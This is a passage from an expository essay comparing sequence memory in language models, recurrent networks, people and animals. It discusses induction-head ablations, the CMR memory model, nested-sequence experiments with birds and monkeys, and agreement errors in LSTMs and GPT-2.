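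The fitted scores also make attention look more graded than it is. A head turns scores into weights by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 6 and 3, their weights are 95 and 5 per cent. A gradual fall-off in scores can therefore produce a sharp peak in what the head copies.

Ji-An and colleagues then ablated the 10 per cent of heads that CMR fitted best. In most of the models, this reduced how much a longer context helped in predicting ordinary text, and did so more than ablating random heads. They acknowledge that other heads may have compensated, and that the ablated heads may have mattered for reasons unrelated to their similarity to CMR.

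### What a model predicts after a repeated word

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, measured the models' output instead. They put 500 common English words, each a single token, in random order and then repeated a word from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability the model assigned, as the next token, to the words at each lag from that word's first position. They repeated this with 5,000 random orders to average out associations between words, such as "blue" and "sky". They tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), each in a base version and one trained further to follow instructions.

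The curve had a sharp peak at +1 in both versions of Qwen and Gemma and in the instruction-tuned Mistral. Base Mistral peaked at 0, so it favoured repeating the same word. Llama's curve was almost flat, with only a slight rise at +1.

When people recall a list, their most common transitions are, in order, +1 (to the next item on the list), −1, +2, −2 and +3. The models favoured only +1, apart from some increases at 0 and near the end of the list. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the peak at +1 suggests a form of retrieval specific to transformers, and not simply a reproduction of human memory.

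The peaks were also low. If a model divided all its probability equally among the 500 words, each would get 0.002. Base Gemma gave the next word a probability of 0.071, but base Qwen gave it only 0.0017, which was still a peak because the other words got even less.

To find out what produced the peaks, the researchers ablated induction heads, starting with the strongest, and compared the results with ablating random heads from outside the 300 strongest. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probability of the next word was 0.014 after ablating 100 induction heads and 0.069 after ablating 100 random ones. The result was less clear in base Gemma, where ablating 100 induction heads removed 97 per cent of the peak and ablating 100 random heads removed 93 per cent. With 30 heads, the figures were 97 and 70 per cent.

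The results for the largest ablations may contain an error. In base Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the probabilities reported after ablating 150 random heads are identical to those for 250, and those for 200 are identical to those for 300.

In most models, ablating random heads raised the peak. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the probability of the next word was about 15 times as high with 20 random heads removed as with one. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally suppress this kind of retrieval. If so, Llama may be able to retrieve the next word even though its curve is flat.

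### Repeating a list from examples

A second experiment by Bajaj and colleagues supports this. They gave the models a prompt with ten lists of 14 letters each. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. Researchers call this a few-shot task because the model has to work out what to do from a few examples. Llama and Qwen learned the task, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably.

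After recalling a letter, the instruction-tuned Llama went on to the next letter in the list with probability 0.98. In the first experiment, the same model barely favoured the next word. The examples may have shown it that order mattered. Reindl and colleagues similarly argue that apes may fail at sequence tasks because they don't realise that order is relevant.

The table shows the probability of going on to the next letter after each ablation:

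| Model | No ablation | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The results from ablating 50 heads are good evidence that induction heads matter for copying a list in order, especially in the two instruction-tuned models. With 100 heads, random ablation did too much damage to be a useful comparison in three of the four models, and the instruction-tuned Qwen did worse after random ablation than after induction-head ablation. In base Llama, ablating 25 random heads also did slightly more harm than ablating 25 induction heads.

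The ablations don't show which of the two induction circuits these heads use, if either. They also don't make the models fail as people do. In the experiment with 500 words, ablating induction heads made Llama and base Mistral more likely to repeat the current word, whereas CMR predicts that someone who misses the next word will often recall another nearby word in the list.

### Models without attention heads

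If people and transformers both favour the next item, they might share a mechanism, or a preference for the next item might be common among systems that learn sequences. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, tested Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma as well as instruction-tuned models from the same four transformer families. The two Mambas are state-space models and have no attention heads. They process a sequence token by token and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. RecurrentGemma is a less clear case because it combines a recurrent state with attention to nearby tokens.

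In the first experiment, one token appeared several times among random tokens and then once more at the end. All seven models raised the probabilities of the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier. The models differed in which of these tokens got the highest probabilities. In Mistral, for example, they were the ones that followed recent appearances, while in Falcon-Mamba they were the ones that followed early appearances.

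In the second, harder experiment, the prompt contained five short episodes, such as X A M and B A H, all with the same middle token and separated by 200 random tokens. The prompt ended with X A, and the correct next token was M. A head that only matched earlier copies of A could not distinguish M from H, so the model also had to use the token before A. The four transformers and RecurrentGemma usually favoured the right answer. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end.

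Bajaj and colleagues also ablated parts of both kinds of model. In each of four transformers, they compared the effects of ablating induction heads and random heads at four ablation sizes. Ablating induction heads reduced the probability of the next token more in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but the typical difference was only about 0.00004.

In the other models, the researchers ablated channels, which are single dimensions of the internal activity. Removing the 5 per cent of channels most influential on the right answer reduced the next-token signal by 98 per cent in Mamba and 93 per cent in Falcon-Mamba, while removing random channels reduced it by 6 and 11 per cent. But the researchers had chosen the influential channels by calculating how much each affected the probability of the right answer, so a large effect was likely. The result shows that a small share of the channels carries much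 of the signal, but not how they compute the next token. The researchers claim only that the channels are "functionally analogous" to induction heads.

These results make a preference for the next item weaker evidence of a human-like mechanism, because several mechanisms, including ones without attention heads, would probably produce it. The gradual fall-off on both sides would be better evidence of a drifting context, but the models' output shows little of it.

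### A network compared with people with amnesia

Recurrent networks match CMR more closely, because they carry a state from one word to the next. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, Salvatore and Zhang (2025) studied a design that engineers developed for machine translation. One recurrent network reads the list, and a second produces the recalled words. An attention mechanism lets the second network draw on every state the first one passed through.

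Salvatore and Zhang map the first network's states to CMR's contexts, and attention to the retrieval of a stored context. As in a transformer, attention computes a weighted average, in this case of the first network's states. They show that averaging CMR's retrieved context over all the words it might have just recalled gives a similar weighted average of its stored contexts. On any single trial, however, CMR retrieves only the context of the word it just recalled. If that word could have been either the first or the last on the list, the average blends two contexts that CMR would never retrieve together.

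Salvatore and Zhang also argue from history that the human design serves a purpose. Engineers tried many designs in search of better translations, while psychologists built CMR to fit human data, and the two fields arrived at similar designs. This resembles the argument that hard tasks make solutions converge, but Salvatore and Zhang end the history at a convenient point. Engineers later moved on to transformers, which lack the recurrent state that makes this network resemble CMR.

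The network predicted the recall patterns of 171 people better than CMR did, though CMR did better when there was less data to learn from. A version trained instead to recall as many words as possible learned to start with the first word and move forward through the list almost every time. Only the best human performers do this. Partly trained versions recalled words more like the average person, with some backward steps and better recall of the last words.

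The comparison with amnesia tests the part of the mapping that concerns attention. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, severely impairs memory for events. Some researchers think this damage stops people from retrieving earlier contexts. In the CMR example, losing the context stored with C would leave matches of 0.60 for D and 0.48 for E but none for A and B. Someone who cannot retrieve earlier contexts should therefore recall less and rarely move backward through the list.

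Patients with amnesia usually recall too few words to test this. Palombo, Di Lascio and colleagues (2018), in *Medial temporal lobe amnesia is associated with a deficit*, solved this problem by presenting each list several times in a loop. Salvatore and Zhang compared their network with that study's results from 10 patients and 16 healthy people. The patients recalled fewer words than the healthy people and, after recalling a word, were much less likely to recall the one just before it in the list.

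The network without attention showed both differences when it had 64 internal units. The match depended heavily on size:

| Internal units | Recall with attention | Recall without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Successful | Almost none |
| 64 | Better | Worse |
| 128 | Near-optimal | About the same |

Salvatore and Zhang treat the number of units in a network as a measure of working memory, the information a person can keep active at one time. The largest network could hold the start of the list in its state and didn't need attention to retrieve it. This fits evidence that damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs performance less when a task stays within working memory. But they had no independent way to decide which network size corresponds to a patient, so if a network matched patients at one size but not at another, the mismatch wouldn't count against the theory.

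The two parts of the match also come from different stages of training. The difference in the number of words recalled appeared in fully trained networks, but the difference in backward steps came from partly trained ones, because the fully trained network with attention hardly ever stepped backward either. The patients still recalled the last words of a list well, whereas the fully trained network without attention learned to start recall at the beginning of the list.

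The researchers had also built much of CMR into the network. Its output rule, like CMR's, compares the current state with the state stored for each word on the list, and it lets the network recall only words from that list. The network without attention kept this rule and the complete store of words and their contexts, and lost only one way of using that store. The loss of backward steps therefore tests whether attention can do what context retrieval does in CMR, but it gives little evidence about whether a network would develop such a system by itself.

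Salvatore and Zhang trained one network with attention and another without it, rather than damaging a trained network. The second network therefore learned its own way of doing the task from the start. Removing attention from the trained network and testing it before and after retraining would have been closer to what happens to a patient.

### How close the correspondence is

The tasks given to people and language models differ more than the shared terms suggest. In free recall, people try to produce as many words from a list as they can. In the 500-word experiment, the language model only predicts what comes next, and the prompt contains no instruction to recall a list. The few-shot task is closer to serial recall, but the intact models copied 14 random letters almost perfectly, which few people could do after one reading.

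Errors could still be informative if people and language models made them under similar conditions. Researchers could make one word in a list hard for a model to retrieve, for instance by adding noise to its internal activity at that position, and then prompt the model with the word before it. If the model used something like CMR's context, it should tend to produce other nearby words instead. If it used an induction head that looks for exactly the next position, it should fail without favouring nearby words.

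People and induction heads may share an algorithm if it is described broadly as using the current item to find an earlier occurrence of it, then using that occurrence to find another item. This description still excludes some alternatives, such as choosing words only by how strongly each remains in memory. But the first of the two induction circuits resembles a simple chain, in which each word leads directly to the next, more than CMR. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

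CMR may not describe people correctly either. Salvatore and Zhang point to a rival theory, Search of Associative Memory, which explains many of the same recall patterns with a short-term and a long-term store. In this theory, people don't bring back earlier contexts. If the theory is right, a network that works like CMR differs from people in the step that the comparison depends on.

The evidence for a shared implementation is weakest. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* describes recordings in which patterns of brain activity became less similar the further apart people had studied two items. A drifting context should produce this result, but it doesn't show how the brain stores the links between contexts and words. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that connections in the hippocampus might store them, but this remains a hypothesis. The implementation varies even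 among transformers. Bajaj and colleagues found that the strength and location of induction heads differed considerably between the four model families, and that ablating heads in only the upper or lower half of a model did less damage than ablating the same number spread throughout it.

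## Nested sequences in animals, people and language models

Order matters more in a sentence than in free recall, because it helps show who did what. A listener sometimes has to use words in the reverse of the order she heard them. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", she hears "mouse" before "cat", but she needs "cat" first, as the subject of "chased", and then "mouse", as the subject of "ran".

Linguists call this centre-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another. If A1 and A2 are the subjects and B1 and B2 are their verbs, the pattern is A1 A2 B2 B1. If the verbs come in the same order as their subjects, A1 A2 B1 B2, the pattern is called crossed.

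Centre-embedding is an example of recursion, in which a process applies to its own output. A rule that puts one clause inside another can apply again to the result, as in "The book that the man who hired me wrote deals with politics", from *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion is central to what makes human language unique. Researchers have since looked for it in other animals.

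### Why AABB became a test of recursion

Animals don't know nouns or verbs, so researchers use two kinds of sound, A and B. They can lengthen ABAB by adding another AB at the end. To lengthen AABB while keeping its pattern, they put another AB in the middle, which gives AAABBB.

A listener can check that A and B alternate by remembering only the last sound. Checking that a run of As is followed by the same number of Bs also requires remembering how many As there were. A device with a fixed number of internal states can't do this if the number of As is unlimited. An animal that learned the AABB pattern therefore seemed to have a kind of grammar that many linguists thought only people had.

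This argument depends on sequences of unlimited length, which no experiment can use. A device with only ten internal states can recognise the pattern perfectly for up to four As. *Structured Sequence Learning*, a review, points out that AABB requires equal numbers of As and Bs but doesn't require any particular A to go with any particular B. A listener could therefore recognise the pattern by counting, but counting the two nouns and two verbs in the sentence about the mouse would not tell her who did the chasing.

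The same review describes an early experiment in which Fitch and Hauser played spoken syllables to people and to cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. One kind of syllable was in a male voice and the other in a female voice. People noticed violations of both patterns, while the tamarins noticed only violations of the alternating one.

People may not have used nesting either. In a later study with the same syllables, people did better on longer sequences, although keeping track of nested pairs should get harder as their number grows. They may have noticed how often the voice changed. It changes once in AABB and three times in ABAB, but with eight syllables it changes once in the first pattern and seven times in the second, which would make the two easier to tell apart.

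### Starlings and zebra finches

Gentner, Fenn and colleagues reported in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds* (2006) that European starlings could learn the AABB pattern. The As were eight rattles and the Bs were eight warbles, all from one starling's song. The researchers trained 11 birds to respond to one pattern and not the other, and nine learned to, after 9,400 to 56,200 trials.

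The researchers took the first four birds whose performance became stable and tested them on new sequences made from the same sounds. They scored the birds with d′, a measure of how well a subject tells two classes apart, regardless of how readily it responds in general. A d′ of 0 is chance. The four birds averaged 2.52 on the training sequences and 1.08 in their first 100 trials with new ones, which correspond to about 90 and 71 per cent correct for a subject with no bias towards responding. The birds also distinguished the two patterns in sequences of six sounds (d′ = 1.37) and eight sounds (d′ = 1.27).

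Gentner and colleagues tried to rule out simpler strategies. For example, a bird that listened only to the first two sounds should tell AAAA from ABBA as easily as AABB from ABAB. The starlings found AAAA and ABBA harder to tell apart. Similar comparisons gave evidence against two other strategies, listening only to the last two sounds and listening for a warble followed by a rattle.

The starlings responded to AAABB differently from both AABB and AAABBB. This is evidence against the possibility that they passed all of these tests by responding to any sequence that starts with two rattles and ends with two warbles, since a bird using that rule should also accept AAABB. The result is also hard to explain by trace memory, because AAABB differs from AABB by only 0.01 with the invented rates used earlier.

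The results don't fit a rule of equal numbers very well either. A bird following that rule should reject ABBB, AAAB, AABBB and AAABB, but the starlings responded to each differently. If they compared the numbers only roughly, they might find AABBB harder to reject than ABBB, but that wouldn't explain why they responded differently to AABBB and AAABB, which are equally unbalanced. Gentner and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler grammar, "however heavily contrived", might account for the birds' behaviour.

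The starlings also heard only familiar sounds in the tests, so what they learned might apply only to rattles and warbles. Zebra finches can learn the same discrimination and extend it to new sounds of the same kinds, but van Heijningen and colleagues concluded in 2009 that simple rules could explain their success. Leiden University's *Songbird passes grammar test using mnemonics* (2009) adds that people also tend to use simpler rules on such tasks, and calls it premature to claim that other species recognise recursive rules.

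### Monkeys, crows and brackets

Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) devised a task in which each A has its own B. They used pairs of brackets that match in shape and colour, so subjects can see which belong together without learning the pairs separately. They tested American adults, Tsimane' adults, American children and rhesus monkeys.

Monkeys and several groups of people learned to touch four brackets on a screen in a nested order, { ( ) }. They then learned a second list with square brackets in place of the round ones, { [ ] }. The researchers next showed the round and square brackets together for the first time and recorded the order in which the subjects touched them. The human groups produced nested orders. The monkeys at first produced nested and crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], equally often, but favoured nested ones after training on two more lists.

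Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave the task to two carrion crows. In the test, the crows got a reward for pecking all four brackets in any order, so the test itself couldn't teach them to nest. There are 24 possible orders:

| Order | Example | Chance | Crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Round opens, square opens, square closes, round closes | 8% | 38% |
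| Crossed | Round opens, square opens, round closes, square closes | 8% | 18% |
| One pair after the other | Round opens, round closes, square opens, square closes | 8% | 8% |
| Any other | Square closes, round opens, square opens, round closes | 75% | 36% |

The crows produced nested orders about as often as the children, and more often than the monkeys did before their extra training. Liao and colleagues conclude that crows can grasp a recursive structure from a few examples. They offer the two birds as proof that this is possible, and don't claim that all crows can do it.

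An experiment with baboons shows how a nested order can arise without a grasp of nesting. Arnaud Rey and colleagues taught baboons to pair symbols, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. When the baboons saw A1 followed by A2, they most often chose B2 and then B1. *Structured Sequence Learning* reports the researchers' explanation that the most recent symbol brings its partner to mind first. A baboon that then picks the remaining partner will produce a nested order.

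Rey and Joël Fagot explained the crows' behaviour in a similar way. As Lind and Jon-And describe, the closing brackets had a border and always came in the second half of the list during training. A crow could therefore have learned to leave bordered symbols until later. If it pecks the opening square bracket and then the opening round one, it pecks the closing round bracket next, because that always came straight after the opening round one in training. Only the closing square bracket is left, so the final order is nested.

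Liao and colleagues had anticipated that crows might combine habits like these, so they also trained the birds on lists of three pairs. In swap trials, they replaced one pair in a list with the pair from the same position in the other list. In joint trials, two of the three pairs came from the same position, for example two outer pairs and a middle one. In that example, no opening bracket had come immediately before its partner in training, so the habit Rey and Fagot describe could not complete a pair. Yet the crows produced a nested order in 31 per cent of joint trials, against a chance rate of less than 1 per cent. Liao and colleagues call this compelling evidence of a recursive strategy.

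This evidence is less compelling than it looks, because memory for position could produce many of these responses. Suppose a crow has learned only how early or late each bracket came in its list. In a joint trial with two outer pairs, it has to guess which outer bracket to open first and, at the end, which to close first. Two of the four combinations are nested, so the crow will produce a nested order half the time if it makes no other mistakes. In a swap trial, every bracket has its own position, so the crow doesn't need to guess.

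If crows make other mistakes equally often in both kinds of trial, they should therefore produce nested orders about half as often in joint trials as in swap trials. They produced them in 31 per cent of joint trials and 65 per cent of swap trials. A wrong guess leads to an order that is neither nested nor completely crossed, which would also explain why only about 1 per cent of the responses were crossed. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position doesn't explain their crows' data, so the birds may have used something more, but the high rate of nested orders in joint trials doesn't show that they did.

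A harder test would be to train an animal on two pairs and then give it three. Liao and colleagues mentioned this proposal but decided against it because even children struggle to extend a nested pattern to deeper levels.

Adults can produce nested sequences, though perhaps not in the way the argument about recursion assumes. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, compared two kinds of memory. A stack releases the most recently added item first, so it naturally produces nested orders. A queue releases items in the order they arrived, which produces crossed orders. Adults learned both patterns and extended them to longer sequences, but they found the crossed pattern easier to learn and produce, which would be surprising if people stored such sequences in a stack. A crow and a person who both produce nested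 brackets may therefore both be using a different mechanism from the one researchers hoped to find.

### From a circuit to a prediction about people

Researchers who study animals usually start with a human ability and look for it in another species. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) instead started with a neural network. They found a circuit in the network, predicted which sentences it would get wrong, and then tested people on those sentences.

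The study examined grammatical number. In "The boy near the cars smiles", the verb has to match the singular "boy", not the closer noun "cars". The network had to keep the subject's number in memory until it reached the verb. It was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units have gates that control when they store, keep and release information. It had 1,300 units and had learned only to predict the next word in about 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia.

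Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units that encoded grammatical number by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how often the network still preferred the right verb form. They then removed the most important units together. They repeated this on 19 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the subject was plural and the noun between it and the verb was singular, average performance fell to chance after they removed just two units.

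The researchers recorded the activity of these units to confirm that they stored grammatical number. In the main network, the activity of the most important unit was positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. It kept the same sign until the verb, even if a noun with the opposite number came in between. The unit's outgoing connections also separated singular verb forms from plural ones. Nineteen of the 20 networks had developed a unit that stored number in much the same way.

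The main network also had about ten short-range units that encoded grammatical number but switched at each new noun or verb. They could handle "The boy smiles", but not a sentence with another noun between the subject and the verb.

A network with these two kinds of unit should fail on the inner verb of a sentence like "The sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the farmer". The long-range unit has to store the number of "sons" until "avoid", so it can't store the number of "girl". The short-range units briefly encode "girl" as singular but switch to plural at "fathers", which leaves the network with no reliable signal that the inner verb should be "loves" and not "love". The network should still get the outer verb right, although that verb is further from its subject.

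Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four kinds of sentence. The table shows the results for the inner or second verb when its subject and the main subject differed in number:

| Example | Prediction from the circuit | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sons say that the boy loves" | Good | Almost perfect | Few errors |
| "The sons say that the boy near the fathers loves" | Good | Almost perfect | Few errors |
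| "The sons that the boy loves avoid" | Uncertain | Many errors, but above chance | More errors |
| "The sons that the boy near the fathers loves avoid" | Poor | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

In the first two kinds of sentence, the verb for "sons" comes before "boy", so the long-range unit is free again by the time the network reaches "boy". Recordings showed this, with the unit's activity returning almost to zero after the first verb.

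### Where people matched the network

The people were 61 native Italian speakers, all psychology students. Each saw 540 sentences, one word every half second, and had to report any mistakes. A third of the sentences contained a verb that didn't agree with its subject in number, and the researchers counted how often people missed the error.

As predicted from the circuit, people made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and the difference affected the inner verb more than the outer one. This pattern is better evidence of a match than a similar overall score would be, because a simple theory based on distance predicts a larger effect on the outer verb.

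A second prediction failed. If people had only one long-range store for number, a mismatch in number between the subjects should have hurt performance much more when "near the fathers" came before the inner verb. It hurt performance somewhat more, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The network and people differed most on the inner verb in the longest sentences. People did slightly better than chance, but the network did worse than chance because it usually made that verb agree in number with the main subject.

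It isn't clear how much that difference shows, because the tasks were not the same. The network chose between two forms of a verb before seeing either, while people judged a verb they had already read. Someone who calls a sentence correct whenever she is unsure can miss more than half of the mistakes even if she sometimes notices them, so missing half of them is not quite the same as guessing between two verb forms.

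A mechanism different from the network's circuit could also produce the pattern that the network predicted. In one theory, people who reach a verb search their memory for a subject with matching features, and errors occur because they sometimes retrieve the wrong noun, not because a store is full. Lakretz and colleagues note that this kind of account would also predict more errors on inner verbs, although nobody had simulated it for their sentences. The matching pattern is therefore evidence that people have a small store for number, but weaker evidence than if the network's circuit were the only likely cause.

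Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people and the network might differ in capacity. The network can track one distant subject at a time, while people might manage two and fail at three. People do find deeper nesting almost impossible to follow, and writers hardly ever use it. Testing this would require sentences with three distant subjects. If they are right, people should make the same kind of error with three that the network makes with two.

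The network's training text contained more words than a child hears in three years, so lack of practice with language doesn't explain its failure. The rarity of nested sentences doesn't seem to fully explain it either, because other recurrent networks trained on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting still failed on deeper ones.

### The same failure in transformers

A transformer can read from earlier words directly, so it doesn't need to hold a subject's number in one unit and might avoid the recurrent network's problem. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on similar sentences in English.

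The models did well on sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", and the largest was close to perfect. But adding three words before the inner verb pushed all four below chance in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", they usually gave "hold" a higher probability than the correct "holds".

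It would be easy to conclude that transformers had developed the same kind of circuit as the recurrent network. But this condition can't show which noun misled them:

| Start of the sentence | If the first noun misleads | If the nearest noun misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys that the man near the cabinet" | hold | holds |
| "The key that the man near the cabinets" | holds | hold |
| "The keys that the man near the cabinets" | hold | hold |

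The right verb is "holds" in every row. The recurrent network's circuit would produce the first kind of mistake, and a habit of matching the closest noun would produce the second. Both would lead to failure in the condition where GPT-2 did worst. The models also had a bias towards plural verbs, perhaps because the English plural form is the same as the basic form of the verb and so appears more often. This bias would make errors more likely whenever the right answer was singular. Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether transformers handle such sentences much as recurrent networks do.

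The title's contrast with people is also indirect, because the experiment tested models on English sentences and included no new human data, while the people in the earlier experiment had read Italian.

### Instructions and practice

Andrew Lampinen objected that people had been better prepared than the models. The Italian students had instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. GPT-2 had to continue each sentence with no indication that grammar mattered. Reindl and colleagues raise the same inference problem about apes, but here the language models may have been at a disadvantage.

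Lampinen gave larger language models a short prompt with example sentences before testing them, and the models did better than the people had. The failures of an old model like GPT-2 are therefore poor evidence of what transformers in general can do with nested sentences.

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training. They may therefore have scored slightly above chance in the final results partly because they learned during the experiment. If so, people in the earlier studies had practice that the models they were compared with did not.

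Giving people and models equal preparation makes only their scores comparable. To compare mechanisms, researchers could give both the same examples and then examine which form of the inner verb they choose in all eight combinations of singular and plural nouns. If the main subject misleads people while the nearest noun misleads a model, they probably reach their answers differently, even if both choose the right verb equally often. If the same nouns mislead both, researchers could find the attention heads that carry grammatical number in the model, ablate them, and test whether the resulting circuit predicts human errors on untested sentences.
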